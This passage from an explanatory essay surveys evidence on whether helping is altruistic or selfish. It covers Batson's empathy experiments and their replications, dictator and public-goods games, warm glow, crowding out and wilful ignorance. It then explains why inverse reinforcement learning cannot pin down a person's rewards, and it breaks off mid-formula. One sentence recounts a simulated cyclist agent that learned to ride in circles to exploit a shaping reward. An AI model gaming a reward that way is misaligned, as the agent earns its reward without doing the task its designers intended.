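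If people with strong concern help only to avoid looking bad, they should help less in secret. Fultz and colleagues found that students who imagined Janet's feelings offered more help than students who read about her objectively, whether their choice was public or secret. In a second experiment, all the students thought nobody would ever know if they refused, and those who reported more concern still offered more help.

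People who can refuse to help in secret avoid blame from others, but they can still feel guilty. In research published in 1988, Batson's group tried to reduce this guilt by giving people an excuse not to help. For example, they told some students that most of the other people asked had declined. Students with little concern for the person in need were much less likely to help when they had this excuse, while students with strong concern tended to help anyway. A defender of egoism could say that strong concern makes the excuse feel inadequate, but would then need to explain why concern has this effect on someone who doesn't care about the person in need.

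### Do the results hold up?

Most of these experiments were small, and many well-known results from small psychology studies have since failed to reappear in larger ones. In *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation or concern about social evaluation?*, McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024) repeated the Janet experiment with about 280 people. They *preregistered* it, recording their predictions and planned analysis before they collected the data.

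People offered about as much time in secret as in public, which counts against the idea that they helped mainly to look good. But those who imagined the writer's feelings did not offer significantly more time than those who tried to be objective, so the original experiment's main effect did not reappear. In a preprint of the paper, the researchers conclude that their results "sit uneasily" with the evidence from 1986.

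People who *reported* more concern did volunteer more. This fits Batson's hypothesis, but it is weaker evidence than an effect of the instructions would have been. The experimenters assigned the instructions at random, whereas people who report more concern may also differ in other ways, such as having more free time or being keener to make friends.

The instructions may have been too weak to affect helping much. They raised reported concern by only about a third of a standard deviation. Given how closely reported concern was related to volunteering, a rise that small would add only about ten minutes to the average offer, which is too little to detect reliably even with 280 people.

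McAuliffe, Carter, Berhane and colleagues (2020), in *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?*, combined many experiments that asked people to stay objective or to imagine another person's feelings. They found that, compared with no instructions, the first request reduced people's concern, but the second did not reliably increase it. So in many experiments, the "high empathy" group may have felt what people normally feel, while the other group suppressed some of its concern.

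Batson's hypothesis doesn't depend on which group the instructions affect, as long as one ends up more concerned than the other. But people who try to be objective may think the experimenter wants them to stay detached, and turn Janet down for that reason rather than because they feel less for her.

The strongest recent evidence for a link between empathy and helping comes from a preregistered study of 680 participants recruited online, which McAuliffe and colleagues published in 2018. People who felt more concern for someone in distress gave that person better support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the researchers' conclusion that the findings were "unambiguously supportive" of the link, which egoists and altruists both accept. The researchers did not repeat the experiments on escape or secrecy, so their study makes it more credible that concern goes with helping but is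 weaker evidence about why.

The title of a newer paper by McCauley and McCullough reports that empathy is "positively correlated, albeit weakly, with prosocial learning", or learning what benefits someone else. McCullough's list of publications gives the paper as in press in 2026. This correlation also doesn't show what the learners ultimately want.

According to In-Mind's article, more than 30 experiments have tested the empathy-altruism hypothesis against egoistic alternatives, with remarkably consistent results. The replication of the Janet experiment is a reason to trust this evidence less than the number of experiments suggests. Repeating the Elaine experiment with several hundred people would be especially useful because its results clearly separate selfish from altruistic motives.

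### Distress that stays with people

Walking away ends distress only for people who can put the victim out of their minds. If your mother were in serious trouble and you left without helping her, you would presumably keep thinking about her. Students who felt strongly for Elaine may have expected the same, and may have taken the shocks to avoid days of unpleasant memories. A purely selfish person with this expectation would help even when free to leave.

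Stocks and his colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying psychological escape: some people expected to forget the person in need soon, while others expected to keep thinking about her. People with strong concern helped more than people with less concern, even when they expected to forget. Ana faces a similar choice, since under option Z she can keep more money and lose the memory that might trouble her.

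Robert Cialdini, a psychologist and one of Batson's main critics, proposed a related explanation in 1987, that concern makes people sad and they help others to cheer themselves up. If so, any other reliable way of improving their mood should work just as well. May describes experiments in which people with strong concern helped just as often when they expected their mood to improve whether or not they helped.

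Sober and Wilson suggested that people may help others to relieve a sadness that ordinary pleasures can't cure. Batson dismissed this as the old theory that people help to escape distress, which he thought his experiments had already refuted. But May points out that the two theories make different predictions. If people help to end a distress that stops when they leave the room, like the noise of an annoying machine, they should help less when leaving is easier. Leaving wouldn't relieve a sadness that lingers, so on Sober and Wilson's theory, making it easier to leave shouldn't reduce helping. Batson's experiments on escape therefore do not refute their theory.

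The study by Stocks and his colleagues counts against the view that people help in order to relieve their own sadness, at least if they expect to stop being sad about someone once they have forgotten her. Sober and Wilson could still say that people want relief now, before the memory fades. But helping Elaine meant taking a series of shocks first, and it is unclear why that would seem the quickest way to feel better.

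People may help because they want to share the joy of someone who recovers. *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991) reports three experiments in which Batson and his colleagues tested this idea. In one, they told only some of the potential helpers that they would hear whether the young woman they helped had improved. People who help in order to share her joy have less reason to help if they will never hear the news. In the other two, people learned how likely it was that a person in need had improved, then chose whether to receive an update. If they wanted to share the person's joy, those who felt strong concern should have been more eager for an update when good news was likely. None of the three experiments matched this theory's predictions, though Sober and Wilson maintain that they do not rule it out.

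### Helping someone who feels like part of oneself

Cialdini later raised a deeper objection. He suggested that when we feel close to people, we partly merge them with ourselves. If Ana no longer distinguishes the stranger from herself, giving him money is not altruism, because she isn't really helping anyone else. Batson accepts that his hypothesis makes sense only if the helper sees herself and the other person as distinct.

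Cialdini and colleagues (1997) asked people how they would respond to someone in need, who ranged from a near stranger to a family member. To measure "oneness", they had people choose which of seven pairs of circles, overlapping to different degrees, represented their relationship with the person, and rate how readily they would use the word "we" for the two of them. In three studies, people's concern for the person no longer predicted helping once the researchers took oneness into account.

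Batson and his colleagues replied the same year that these studies had several methodological problems. They ran two experiments designed to avoid those problems, and concern again led to helping. The large online study of 2018 also favours Batson, since concern predicted how well people supported the person in distress and feelings of oneness did not explain the link.

There is also some doubt about what the circles measure. Ana can think that the stranger is very like her, or feel that they belong together, without thinking that he *is* her. Her gift would be selfish only if she thought he was her. The Stanford entry compares this with a 30-year-old who saves for her old age. She may have little in common with herself at 70, but she will still be the one who spends the money. May remarks that someone who really believed he existed in two separate bodies would be deluded.

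The Elaine experiments also fit badly with literal merging. A student who thought Elaine was literally herself would gain little by changing places, since she would get the shocks either way. She might want the less sensitive of her two bodies to get them, but then stronger shocks should not have made her less willing to switch.

Merging does matter if we interpret it more loosely. Someone who treats a friend's money as "ours" may weigh the friend's dollars as heavily as her own, which is an altruism weight of 1 in the model. Closeness would then explain why she cares about her friend, and she could still care about him for his own sake.

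### Toddlers who help

Warneken and Tomasello studied whether 18-month-olds would help an adult they hardly knew. In one task, an experimenter hanging up washing dropped a clothespin and tried unsuccessfully to reach it. Children crossed the room, picked it up and handed it to him, although nobody had asked them to. They did this less often when he had thrown the pin down on purpose, so they were apparently responding to his problem and not just to an object on the floor.

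In later studies, children helped even when they had to leave a new toy or climb over obstacles, and even when their parents were out of the room. Chimpanzees sometimes help spontaneously too, which suggests that the tendency may be older than our species.

These studies control for selfish motives much less thoroughly than Batson's do. The children may have been praised for helping at home, hoped for the experimenter's approval, or enjoyed handing things to people. The experimenters did not offer them an easier way to get any of these benefits, whereas Batson offered his students an easier way to escape distress. The children's age makes it less likely that they were managing their reputations, because children seem to start doing this in sophisticated ways only when they are older.

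Batson (2009) thinks that much of the helping by children and other primates probably doesn't come from empathic concern. It may not be altruistic at all, or it may come from another source of altruism that psychologists haven't yet identified. He does not claim that empathy is the only source of altruism.

### Explanations that remain

Batson's group tested one selfish motive at a time, and Cialdini objected that people may have several. A student might take Elaine's shocks because she fears what the experimenter will think, and befriend Janet in secret because she expects to feel guilty if she doesn't. Each experiment would rule out one of these motives while another led her to help. Ana's case was similar when either her concern for the stranger or her warm glow was enough to make her choose Y.

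Batson thinks no combination of the known egoistic explanations fits all of the results. He also assumes that the experiments are similar enough to need a single explanation, which is questionable. One way to make progress would be to remove several selfish benefits of helping in the same experiment. An experimenter could let people refuse in secret and leave immediately, lead them to expect that they will forget the whole thing, and give them a good excuse for refusing. If people with strong concern still helped more than the rest, few of the usual rewards could explain the difference.

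However, Batson's experiments do not rule out fear of divine punishment as a motive for helping. The Stanford entry points out that many people believe in a supernatural being who knows what they do and think, and who may punish them for it. If they also believe that God is especially likely to punish them for ignoring people they feel sorry for, they have a selfish reason to help Janet even in secret and to take Elaine's place even when they could leave.

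Experimenters could easily test this idea by repeating the secret version of the Janet study with people who believe in divine punishment and people who don't. If fear of that punishment explains the effect of concern on helping, the effect should disappear among the unbelievers. If it explains only part, the effect should be smaller among them. Until somebody does this, Batson can't say that he has eliminated every plausible egoistic explanation.

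The experiments also don't rule out duty or norm-following. Someone who believes she must help people in need has no reason to stop helping when she can easily leave or when nobody will know, so she behaves like an altruist in both experiments.

The Elaine results make it unlikely that the students were simply following a general duty to relieve suffering. If they had been, they should have helped whether or not Elaine shared their interests, but only 2 of the 11 who found her different and were free to leave took her place. The results fit better with a more selective rule, such as "look after people like yourself", or with a general duty that people tend to remember only when they feel sorry for someone.

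An experimenter could separate duty from concern by offering people a choice between keeping their rule and doing more good for the person in need, much as option P does for Ana. Psychologists have mostly asked people about their principles instead. In their version of the Janet study, McCauley and colleagues included a questionnaire on the "principle of care", the belief that one should help people in need. They wanted to know whether people who hold this principle want to help others or to avoid disapproval, and found no evidence that the principle reflects altruistic motivation.

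## What experiments on giving show

Economists usually study generosity by giving people money and seeing how much they pass on. In the *dictator game*, one person, the dictator, decides how to split money with an anonymous stranger. The stranger can't refuse the split or retaliate, and the two never play again. Ana's choice between X and Y is a small dictator game, and Andreoni and Miller's students played one in which the price of giving varied.

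Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler ran the first dictator game in 1986, as List (2007) recounts in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*. They asked students to imagine dividing 20 dollars with another student, either evenly or by keeping 18 and giving 2. Three-quarters chose the even split. When Forsythe and colleagues later used real money, dictators gave away about 20 percent on average. Many experiments since have found a similar average, usually with more than 60 percent of dictators giving something.

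Economists first read these gifts as a sign that dictators care about what the stranger gets, because a gift in this game can't buy a favour or prevent revenge. In the simple model, giving a dollar at a cost of a dollar makes sense only when the altruism weight λ is at least 1. But a dictator could still be giving for a warm glow, to look fair to the stranger, or because she follows a rule.

### When other people give more

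James Andreoni proposed the theory of warm glow in 1989 because people's donations did not fit the theory that they care only about what a charity achieves. Suppose a giver has income *w* and gives *g*, so that she keeps *x* = *w* − *g*. Other people give *h*, so the charity gets *G* = *g* + *h* in total. Her utility U could then take one of these forms:

- U(x, G) if she is a *pure altruist*, who cares about what she keeps and what the charity gets
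- U(x, g) if she gives only for the warm glow, and so cares about her own gift whatever the charity gets
- U(x, G, g) if she is an *impure altruist*, who has both motives

A pure altruist cares how much a charity receives, regardless of who gives it. Suppose she has 40 dollars, others have given 4, and she wants to keep as much as the charity gets. She gives 18, which leaves 22 for each. The government then taxes her 6 dollars and gives the money to the charity. She now gives 12, so she and the charity still have 22 each. Economists call this fall in private giving *crowding out*, and it is complete here because her gift falls by the full 6 dollars.

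Someone who gives half her income for the warm glow would cut her gift by only 3 dollars, from 20 before the tax to 17 after it. She would give less solely because the tax reduced her income.

Researchers have usually tested for altruism by measuring crowding out once. If it was less than complete, they rejected pure altruism. But Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, show that one measurement can't reveal how much each motive matters. They use the formula

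U = (1 − α − β) ln x + α ln G + β ln g

where α is the weight on what the charity gets and β the weight on the warm glow. Suppose a giver with 40 dollars cuts her gift by 80 cents for each dollar of tax when others have given 10. Warm glow could then make up 4 percent of her total weight on giving, or 20 percent, or half. It could even be her only motive, since someone who gives away 80 percent of her income for the glow also gives 80 cents less when she is a dollar poorer.

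The solution is to measure crowding out more than once, when the charity has little and when it has a lot. As the charity gets richer, another dollar does less good, but the giver gets the same glow from a gift of the same size. An impure altruist should therefore act almost like a pure altruist when the charity has little, and more like someone who gives for the glow when it has a lot.

Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues tested this with 85 students in Pittsburgh, each paired with a different child whose home had extensive fire damage. A foundation gave a fixed amount to buy books for the child, and the student could add to it. The students knew that nobody else was giving these children books. Each student made six decisions with different amounts of money, and the experimenters carried out one, chosen at random.

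| Foundation's gift | Student's money | Fall in student's gift per dollar shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from $4 to $10 | Falls from $46 to $40 | 97 cents |
| Rises from $28 to $34 | Falls from $46 to $40 | 82 cents |

The first figure is too close to a dollar to rule out pure altruism, but the second is low enough to reject it. A researcher who took only one of these measurements would have reached the right or wrong conclusion depending on how much the foundation gave.

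The evidence that crowding out fell between the two levels is weaker, because chance alone would produce a drop that large about 7 times in 100. The result was clearer in a related comparison, where the foundation gave more and the student's money stayed at 40 dollars. Students then cut their gifts by about 64 cents per extra dollar from the foundation at the low level and 42 cents at the high one.

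For the students as a group, the researchers estimated α at 0.594 and β at 0.021, so warm glow made up about 3 percent of the weight on giving. When they fitted the formula to each student separately, they classified 37 as pure altruists, 33 as impure altruists and 8 as giving only for warm glow. They couldn't estimate weights for the other 7, who too often gave all or nothing, or nearly so.

These students gave half their money on average, and most of them clearly responded to how much the child already had. That is good evidence against the idea that people give only for the warm glow, but it doesn't show that the students ultimately wanted the child to be better off. A student who gave to stop feeling sad about the child would also give less once somebody else had bought the books, and so would look like a pure altruist. The 3 percent figure also may not apply elsewhere, since a child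 who has just lost her things in a fire may arouse more concern than most causes do. Earlier laboratory estimates of crowding out range from none to complete, and Eckel, Grossman and Johnston (2005) found both extremes, depending on how they described the tax.

### Paying to leave unnoticed

Ana might give because she thinks the stranger expects it. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, tested this by letting dictators leave the game without the stranger ever learning that it existed.

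In the first study, 40 dictators each decided how to divide 10 dollars with a stranger. Before telling the strangers anything, the experimenters unexpectedly offered each dictator 9 dollars instead. If she took it, the stranger would get nothing and would never know there had been a game. Eleven of the 40 accepted.

Leaving is hard to explain with any of the theories economists had been using. A dictator who leaves gets 9 dollars and the stranger gets nothing. If she had stayed and kept all 10, the stranger would still have got nothing, so no value of λ makes leaving her best choice. She gets no warm glow from leaving either, since she gives nothing.

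In a second study, the experimenters repeated this game with 21 dictators and ran a private version with 24 others. In the private version, the stranger received any gift as an unexplained extra payment, and wouldn't learn about the game even if the dictator stayed. Nine of the 21 dictators left the ordinary game, but only one of the 24 left the private one. People probably didn't leave the ordinary game to escape a difficult decision, or because the experimenters had suggested leaving, since both reasons apply equally to the private game.

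Dana and colleagues suggest a simple model of what these people wanted. If a dictator gives *m* out of 10 dollars and thinks the stranger expects *e*, the outcome is worth

10 − m − a·|e − m|

to her, where *a* measures how much she minds departing from what he expects. Suppose she thinks he expects 5 dollars. With *a* = 2, she gives him 5, which is worth 5 to her. With *a* = 1/2, she gives him nothing, which is worth 7.50. In both cases she would rather leave, because he then expects nothing and she has 9 dollars. This explains why even some of the dictators who had planned to keep everything paid a dollar to leave.

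Across the two ordinary games, 43 dictators had planned to give something. An observer who saw only those plans would have estimated that λ was at least 1 for all 43. But 17 of them then took the 9 dollars and left the stranger with nothing. The original options didn't include a way to avoid being asked, so the observer couldn't have separated the people who wanted the stranger to have money from those who didn't want to disappoint him.

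Samuel Gaertner (1973) found something similar in an earlier study outside the laboratory. A caller who sounded African American telephoned white liberals and conservatives, said he had dialled the wrong number with his last dime, and asked them to call a tow truck. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help if they heard the request, but they were also more likely to hang up before he could make it.

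At least some people in these games care about the stranger. In the private version, 13 of the 24 dictators gave something even though the recipient would never know where the money came from, and a quarter of them gave half. The average gift was 1.79 dollars, compared with 2.67 in the ordinary game, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance.

### Choosing not to know

A person can also avoid being generous by not finding out how her choice affects someone else. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), dictators chose between A, which paid them 6 dollars and the other person 1, and B, which paid each of them 5. In this version, 74 percent chose B.

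In another version, dictators still got 6 dollars from A and 5 from B, but they didn't know what the other person would get. The other person's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, so that he got 5 from A and 1 from B. Dictators could find out for free by clicking a button, yet 44 percent chose without doing so. When the payments were the same as in the first version, only 37 percent of dictators chose B.

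A dictator who picks B in the first version because she cares about the other person must have a λ above 1/4, since 5 + 5λ is then more than 6 + λ. Suppose her λ is 1. If she doesn't look, her best choice is A, which is worth 9 to her on average. If she looks, she can choose B when their interests conflict, which is worth 10, and A when they don't, which is worth 11. Looking is therefore worth 1.50 to her, and it is free. Everybody with a λ above 1/4 should look. If 74 percent had chosen B out of concern for the other person, at least 74 percent should have looked.

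Dana, Weber and Kuang conclude that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair "either to themselves or others". Unlike someone who leaves a game unnoticed, a person who declines to find out how her choice affects the other player may be trying to keep a good opinion of herself.

But people might avoid clicking because it is a nuisance or delays their payment. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment on the experiment, removed these explanations by having each dictator open one of two folders, so that staying ignorant took as much effort as finding out. They also made choices anonymous even to the experimenters. When the payments were visible, 78 percent chose B, compared with 22 percent when the payments were hidden and the interests conflicted. Only 27 people made these choices, so the exact figures are unreliable, but chance does not easily explain so large a difference.

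Larger samples show a smaller effect. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023) combines data from 6,531 participants and finds that 40 percent avoided information they could easily have had. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they received it automatically, compared with a drop of 37 points in the original experiment.

How many people stay ignorant also depends heavily on the details of the experiment. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, report rates from 16 to 73 percent across 14 studies. Ignorance is much less common when the information appears by default and people have to act to avoid it. In one experiment, it also fell substantially when people chose on one screen whether to see the information and divided the money on the next. Some studies, including ones with Norwegian participants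 and with charitable donations, didn't find the effect.

Some of this ignorance may come from inattention rather than a search for an excuse. But Grossman and Hua also describe experiments in which people readily looked once ignorance no longer excused selfishness. That is hard to explain if they simply hadn't noticed the button. A few people avoid the information so that they won't be tempted away from helping.

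If Ana chooses A without looking, an observer can't safely infer that she has a low λ, because she might well choose B if someone told her the payments. He also can't safely infer from her choosing B when she can see the payments that she would look if they were hidden. To predict what she will do when she doesn't yet know how her choices affect others, he has to observe her when she is free not to find out.

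### Adding an option to take

List changed the menu in a different way, by letting dictators take money from the other person. In the basic version of his experiment, each person started with 5 dollars, and the dictator had another 5 to give from. In the second version, she could also take up to 1 dollar of the other person's money, and in the third, up to 5. In the last, she could take up to 5, but both people had first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

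| Version | Number of dictators | Gave something | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can only give | 24 | 71% | $1.33 given |
| Can take up to $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 given |
| Can take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | $2.48 taken |
| Can take up to $5, money earned | 47 | 6% | $1.00 taken |

Giving fell by half when people could also take a single dollar. If people had a fixed ranking of outcomes, this option should hardly have affected those who wanted to give. A dictator who gives a dollar in the basic version ends up with $9 and leaves the other person with $6, when she could have had $10 and left him $5. If she prefers this, it would be odd for her to want $11 for herself and $4 for him. Nicholas Bardsley had also found, in an experiment before List's, that people give less when they can take.

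List thinks the available options affect what people believe others expect of them. When a dictator can only give, keeping everything is the most selfish thing she can do. When she can also take 5 dollars, she can give nothing and still show some restraint. She could also get a warm glow from not taking, and feel less need to give.

An observer who applied the simple model to each menu separately would draw different conclusions about a dictator who transfers nothing. If she can only give, he would conclude that her λ is at most 1. If she can also take, she has turned down 5 extra dollars so that the other person could keep them, so her λ must be at least 1. Because she also chose not to give, he would have to set λ at exactly 1. In the version with earned money, 66 percent of dictators neither gave nor took. It is much more likely that they followed a rule against taking what someone else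 has worked for than that they all happened to value a stranger's dollar exactly as much as their own.

List's figures come from different groups of people, so we can't tell from them which individuals would have changed their minds. *Wigglers and the Willing*, a preprint, proposes giving the same person several menus. She divides money first between herself and someone else, then between two other people, and then between herself and someone else again, but this time she can plausibly deny responsibility for the result. The second choice shows what she thinks is fair when her own money isn't at stake. An observer can compare it with the first to see how far self-interest pulls her away from that, and compare the first with the third to see how much she relies on having an excuse.

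### Generosity by mistake

Some people who seem generous may just be confused. This is especially a problem in *public-goods games*, where members of a group decide how much to pay into a shared pot. Suppose there are four players and every dollar in the pot becomes $1.60, which they share equally. A player who pays in a dollar gets only 40 cents back, while the other three gain $1.20 between them. A player who wants only money should pay in nothing, so any mistake she makes benefits the others. In experiments, people typically pay in about half their money at first and less as the game goes on.

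Max Burton-Chellew, a researcher at Oxford, describes several tests of the confusion theory in The Conversation's *Does behavioral economics show people are altruistic or just confused?* (2015). He and his colleagues designed a game in which paying in was best for both the player and the group, so that mistakes hurt everyone. Players made mistakes just as often. For example, if each dollar in the pot became 6 dollars, a player would get back 1.50 for every dollar she paid in, and the others would gain 4.50. If her failure to pay in were a considered preference, she would have to be spiteful, with a λ below −1/9. It seems more likely that she misunderstood the game.

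In another test, some players received no instructions and thought they were dealing with a "black box" rather than other people. They paid in about as much as players who knew the rules and knew that others would benefit. The researchers also compared rules that players might follow to adjust over time. A rule of repeating whatever had raised one's own earnings, and reversing whatever had lowered them, helped to explain decisions in all three versions of the game they studied, while a rule based on the other players' earnings didn't help in any of them.

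Other researchers reply that players understand these games and are willing to cooperate as long as others do. They think payments fall over time because players see that others aren't doing their share. As evidence, they point out that players tend to match what the rest of the group pays in. Burton-Chellew also found this pattern in the standard game, but it disappeared when players had more information about one another's earnings, so he thinks players may copy others because they are unsure what to do.

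Such confusion is a good reason not to read altruism directly from payments into a pot. It explains gifts in the dictator game less convincingly, because a dictator needs to understand only that she doesn't keep the money she gives away. Confused people would also be unlikely to give as consistently as Andreoni and Miller's students did when the price of giving changed.

People who understand a choice can still make mistakes, so even a selfish Ana would sometimes pick Y. In a dictator game where she can only give, her best choice is to give nothing, so any mistake makes her look generous. An observer who treated every gift as deliberate would overestimate her λ.

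Hutcherson, Bushong and Rangel (2015) put this idea into a model of how the brain makes such decisions. In their model, a person weighs her own payoff and the other person's, and noisy evidence for one option or the other builds up until it reaches a threshold. They found that the model fitted people's choices, their response times, and activity in several brain areas. The model implies that if people value their own money more than other people's, some of their generous choices are mistakes.

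Ana may have made a mistake, or she may have just cared more about the stranger that day. One way to find out would be to show her the choice again and ask whether she wants to change it.

### Decision speed and brain scans

A model in which evidence builds up over time also predicts how long people take to choose. When two options are worth almost the same to someone, the evidence builds slowly and the choice takes longer. If Ana's λ is 0.7, X is worth 7.4 to her and Y is worth 7.5, so she should take a long time to pick Y. If her λ is 2, X is worth 10 and Y is worth 14, so she should pick Y quickly. She picks Y in both cases, so an observer would need to know how long she took to have a chance of telling them apart.

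Sophie Bavard and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can learn how selfish or generous others are from their choices and decision times in a dictator game. Each participant sometimes saw only the choices, sometimes only how long each choice took, and sometimes both or neither. Even when participants saw only the decision times, they could infer the dictators' preferences to some extent.

Decision speed helps to measure how strong a preference is, but not the motive behind it. If Ana has a λ of zero and a warm glow worth 6 dollars, Y is again worth 4 dollars more to her than X, so she should choose it as quickly as she would with a λ of 2. Speed also depends on things unrelated to her values, such as whether she is tired or still reading the instructions. The observer needs to know how quickly she usually decides before he can treat a pause as a sign of doubt.

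Brain scans might provide more direct evidence of motive. Grit Hein and colleagues (2016) gave people different reasons to be generous to a partner. They tried to arouse empathy by having participants watch the partner receive painful shocks, and a wish to return a favour by having the partner give up money to spare the participant pain. Participants then divided money with their partners while lying in a brain scanner.

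A computer program could use the way brain regions influenced one another to distinguish, well above chance, whether the researchers had aroused empathy or a wish to return a favour. How active particular regions were didn't reveal the motive. When people acted from empathy, the anterior cingulate cortex strongly influenced the anterior insula (both areas respond to other people's pain). When people were returning a favour, the insula also strongly influenced the ventral striatum, an area involved in reward.

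So two people who make the same gift can differ in measurable ways that match different causes of giving. But the researchers could train their program only because they already knew which motive they had aroused in each person. Somebody who gives outside the laboratory might have a mixture of these motives, or another one such as duty, which the program would have to classify as one of the two it was trained on. The scans also can't settle the dispute about egoism, because the experiment did not separate concern for the partner from a wish to end one's own distress.

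## Separating self-interest from concern for others in behavioural data

Most observers have only a record of what somebody did, with no brain scans and no control over the options she was offered. They must infer from that record how much she cares about herself and about others, and how reliably she acts on either concern.

Suppose the record shows that Ana picks Y over X nine times in ten. In the noisy-choice formula, odds of 9 to 1 mean that β times the difference in value between Y and X is about 2.2, the natural logarithm of 9. If Ana cares only about her own money and the stranger's, Y is worth 3λ − 2 more to her than X, so

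β(3λ − 2) ≈ 2.2

This is one equation with two unknowns. An altruism weight λ of 1 fits if the consistency parameter β is 2.2, and a λ of 1.4 fits if β is 1. A λ of 0.7 with a β of 22 also fits, and describes someone who cares barely enough to give but chooses very consistently. If Ana also gets a warm glow worth *g*, the equation becomes β(3λ + *g* − 2) ≈ 2.2, and she may have no concern for the stranger (λ = 0), with a *g* of 4.2 and a β of 1. Watching her choose between X and Y another thousand times would give a more precise estimate of the 2.2, but wouldn't separate the effects of concern, warm glow and consistency.

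### Choices that would tell the explanations apart

Other choices would help. The table shows how often Ana would make each one under three of these explanations.

| Choice | λ = 1, β = 2.2 | λ = 1.4, β = 1 | Glow of 4.2, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks Y in the original situation | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Takes 6 dollars rather than 5, with no effect on the stranger | 90% | 73% | 73% |
| Picks Y when it leaves her only 1 dollar | 1% | 31% | 31% |
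| Picks Y when the stranger gets 5 whatever she does | 1% | 12% | 90% |

When only her own money is at stake, neither λ nor the glow matters, so Ana's answers depend on β alone. Learning β this way is slow, because even an inconsistent Ana usually takes the larger amount. The observer would need about 30 such choices, on average, to favour one value of β over the other by 20 to 1. A higher price can be quicker. A single choice of Y when it leaves her only 1 dollar is about 26 times as likely with a λ of 1.4 and a β of 1 as with a λ of 1 and a β of 2.2. But the price can't separate care from glow, because 1.4 times the stranger's extra 3 dollars is also 4.2, so the observer needs the guarantee to tell them apart.

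An observer with all this evidence could estimate β from Ana's choices about her own money, the glow from the guarantee, and λ from the original choice, but he would have to assume that β is the same throughout. If Ana is careless when choosing between 5 and 6 dollars for herself but thinks hard when somebody else is affected, he might measure a β of 1 from the choices about her own money and apply it to the choice that affects somebody else, where the true value is 2.2. He would then estimate her λ as 1.4 when it is really 1.

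He would also be relying on money, because counting each of Ana's own dollars as one gives him a fixed unit for everything else. If she instead spends a Saturday helping a friend move house, he also has to infer from her behaviour what the Saturday was worth to her.

### Many rewards for the same behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning generally, many reward functions can explain the same choices. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that a function giving every action the same reward can explain anything a perfect chooser does, because every action is then equally good. This function can be ruled out if the agent's choices are noisy and it chooses some actions more often than others, since an indifferent agent would choose each equally often. Many other reward functions would still fit the choices.

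As an example, suppose Ana buys groceries for an elderly neighbour. She can stay at home or go shopping, and once she has the bags she can deliver them or throw them away. Her rewards might be those of a helper or those of a shopper:

| | Ana the helper | Ana the shopper |
|---|---|---|
| Staying at home | 0 | 0 |
| Going shopping | −1 | 3 |
| Delivering the bags | 10 | 6 |
| Throwing the bags away | 0 | −4 |

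The helper finds shopping a chore and does it for the neighbour. The shopper enjoys coming out of the shop with full bags and is a little sorry to part with them. For both, shopping and delivering is worth 9 in total, shopping and throwing the bags away is worth −1, and staying at home is worth 0. Once they have the bags, delivering them is worth 10 more to both than throwing them away. If they have the same β, the helper will choose each action as often as the shopper does.

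The shopper's rewards are the helper's with 4 added for getting the bags and 4 taken off for parting with them. This is an instance of *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed leaves the best course of action unchanged. Each situation gets a number, its potential, and then

new reward = old reward + γ × potential of the next situation − potential of the current one

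where γ, the *discount factor*, says how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. (The example ignores discounting, so γ is 1. Having the bags has a potential of 4, and everything else has a potential of 0.) Subtracting the potential when the agent leaves a situation is essential. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a simulated cyclist that got a reward for moving towards its goal but no penalty for moving away, and so learned to ride in circles.

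Cao and colleagues show that behaviour leaves one unknown for every situation, however long the observer watches. With *n* situations and *k* actions in each, there are *nk* rewards to find, but the probabilities of the actions in a situation must add up to 1, so behaviour provides only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers. In the grocery example, the observer must work out four rewards from two independent probabilities. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to continuous ranges of situations and actions, where potential shaping is again the main thing that behaviour in a fixed environment can't determine.

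The ambiguity is often harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that an observer doesn't need a unique reward function if all the candidates lead to the same result for his purpose. Someone who wants to do Ana's errand exactly as she would can use either column of the table. But the two columns predict different choices if the neighbour moves away and a shopping trip ends when Ana leaves the shop. The helper then stays at home, because the trip is worth −1 to her, while the shopper still goes, because it is worth 3.

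Economists usually remove the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in each situation in advance. For example, when they study how bus operators decide to replace engines, they treat the cost of a new engine as known. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that this is enough to recover all the other rewards, and calls it a normalization because it doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. If the observer sets the rewards for staying at home and for throwing the bags away to 0, only the helper's rewards fit. But if Ana is actually the shopper, he will mistake her for the helper and wrongly expect her to stay at home once the neighbour has gone.

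A safer way is to watch Ana in a second environment. A single observation of her after the neighbour moves would show whether she was helping the neighbour or just shopping. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines the rewards up to a constant, so the only thing left unknown is a number added equally to all of them. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes ambiguity that further observation can remove from ambiguity that comes only from how the rewards are written down.

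Two environments can differ and still be too similar for an observer to tell two reward functions apart. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this happens when reshaping the rewards with one set of potentials in the first environment gives the same result as reshaping them with another set in the second. The original and reshaped reward functions then both fit everything the observer has seen in both environments.

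### Changing the company instead of the environment

Villin and Dimitrakakis apply this idea to people who affect one another. Instead of moving an agent to a new environment, they give it new partners. In a group of *n* agents, agent *i* tries to maximise

R_i = r_i + [λ_i / (n − 1)] × (the sum of the others' intrinsic rewards)

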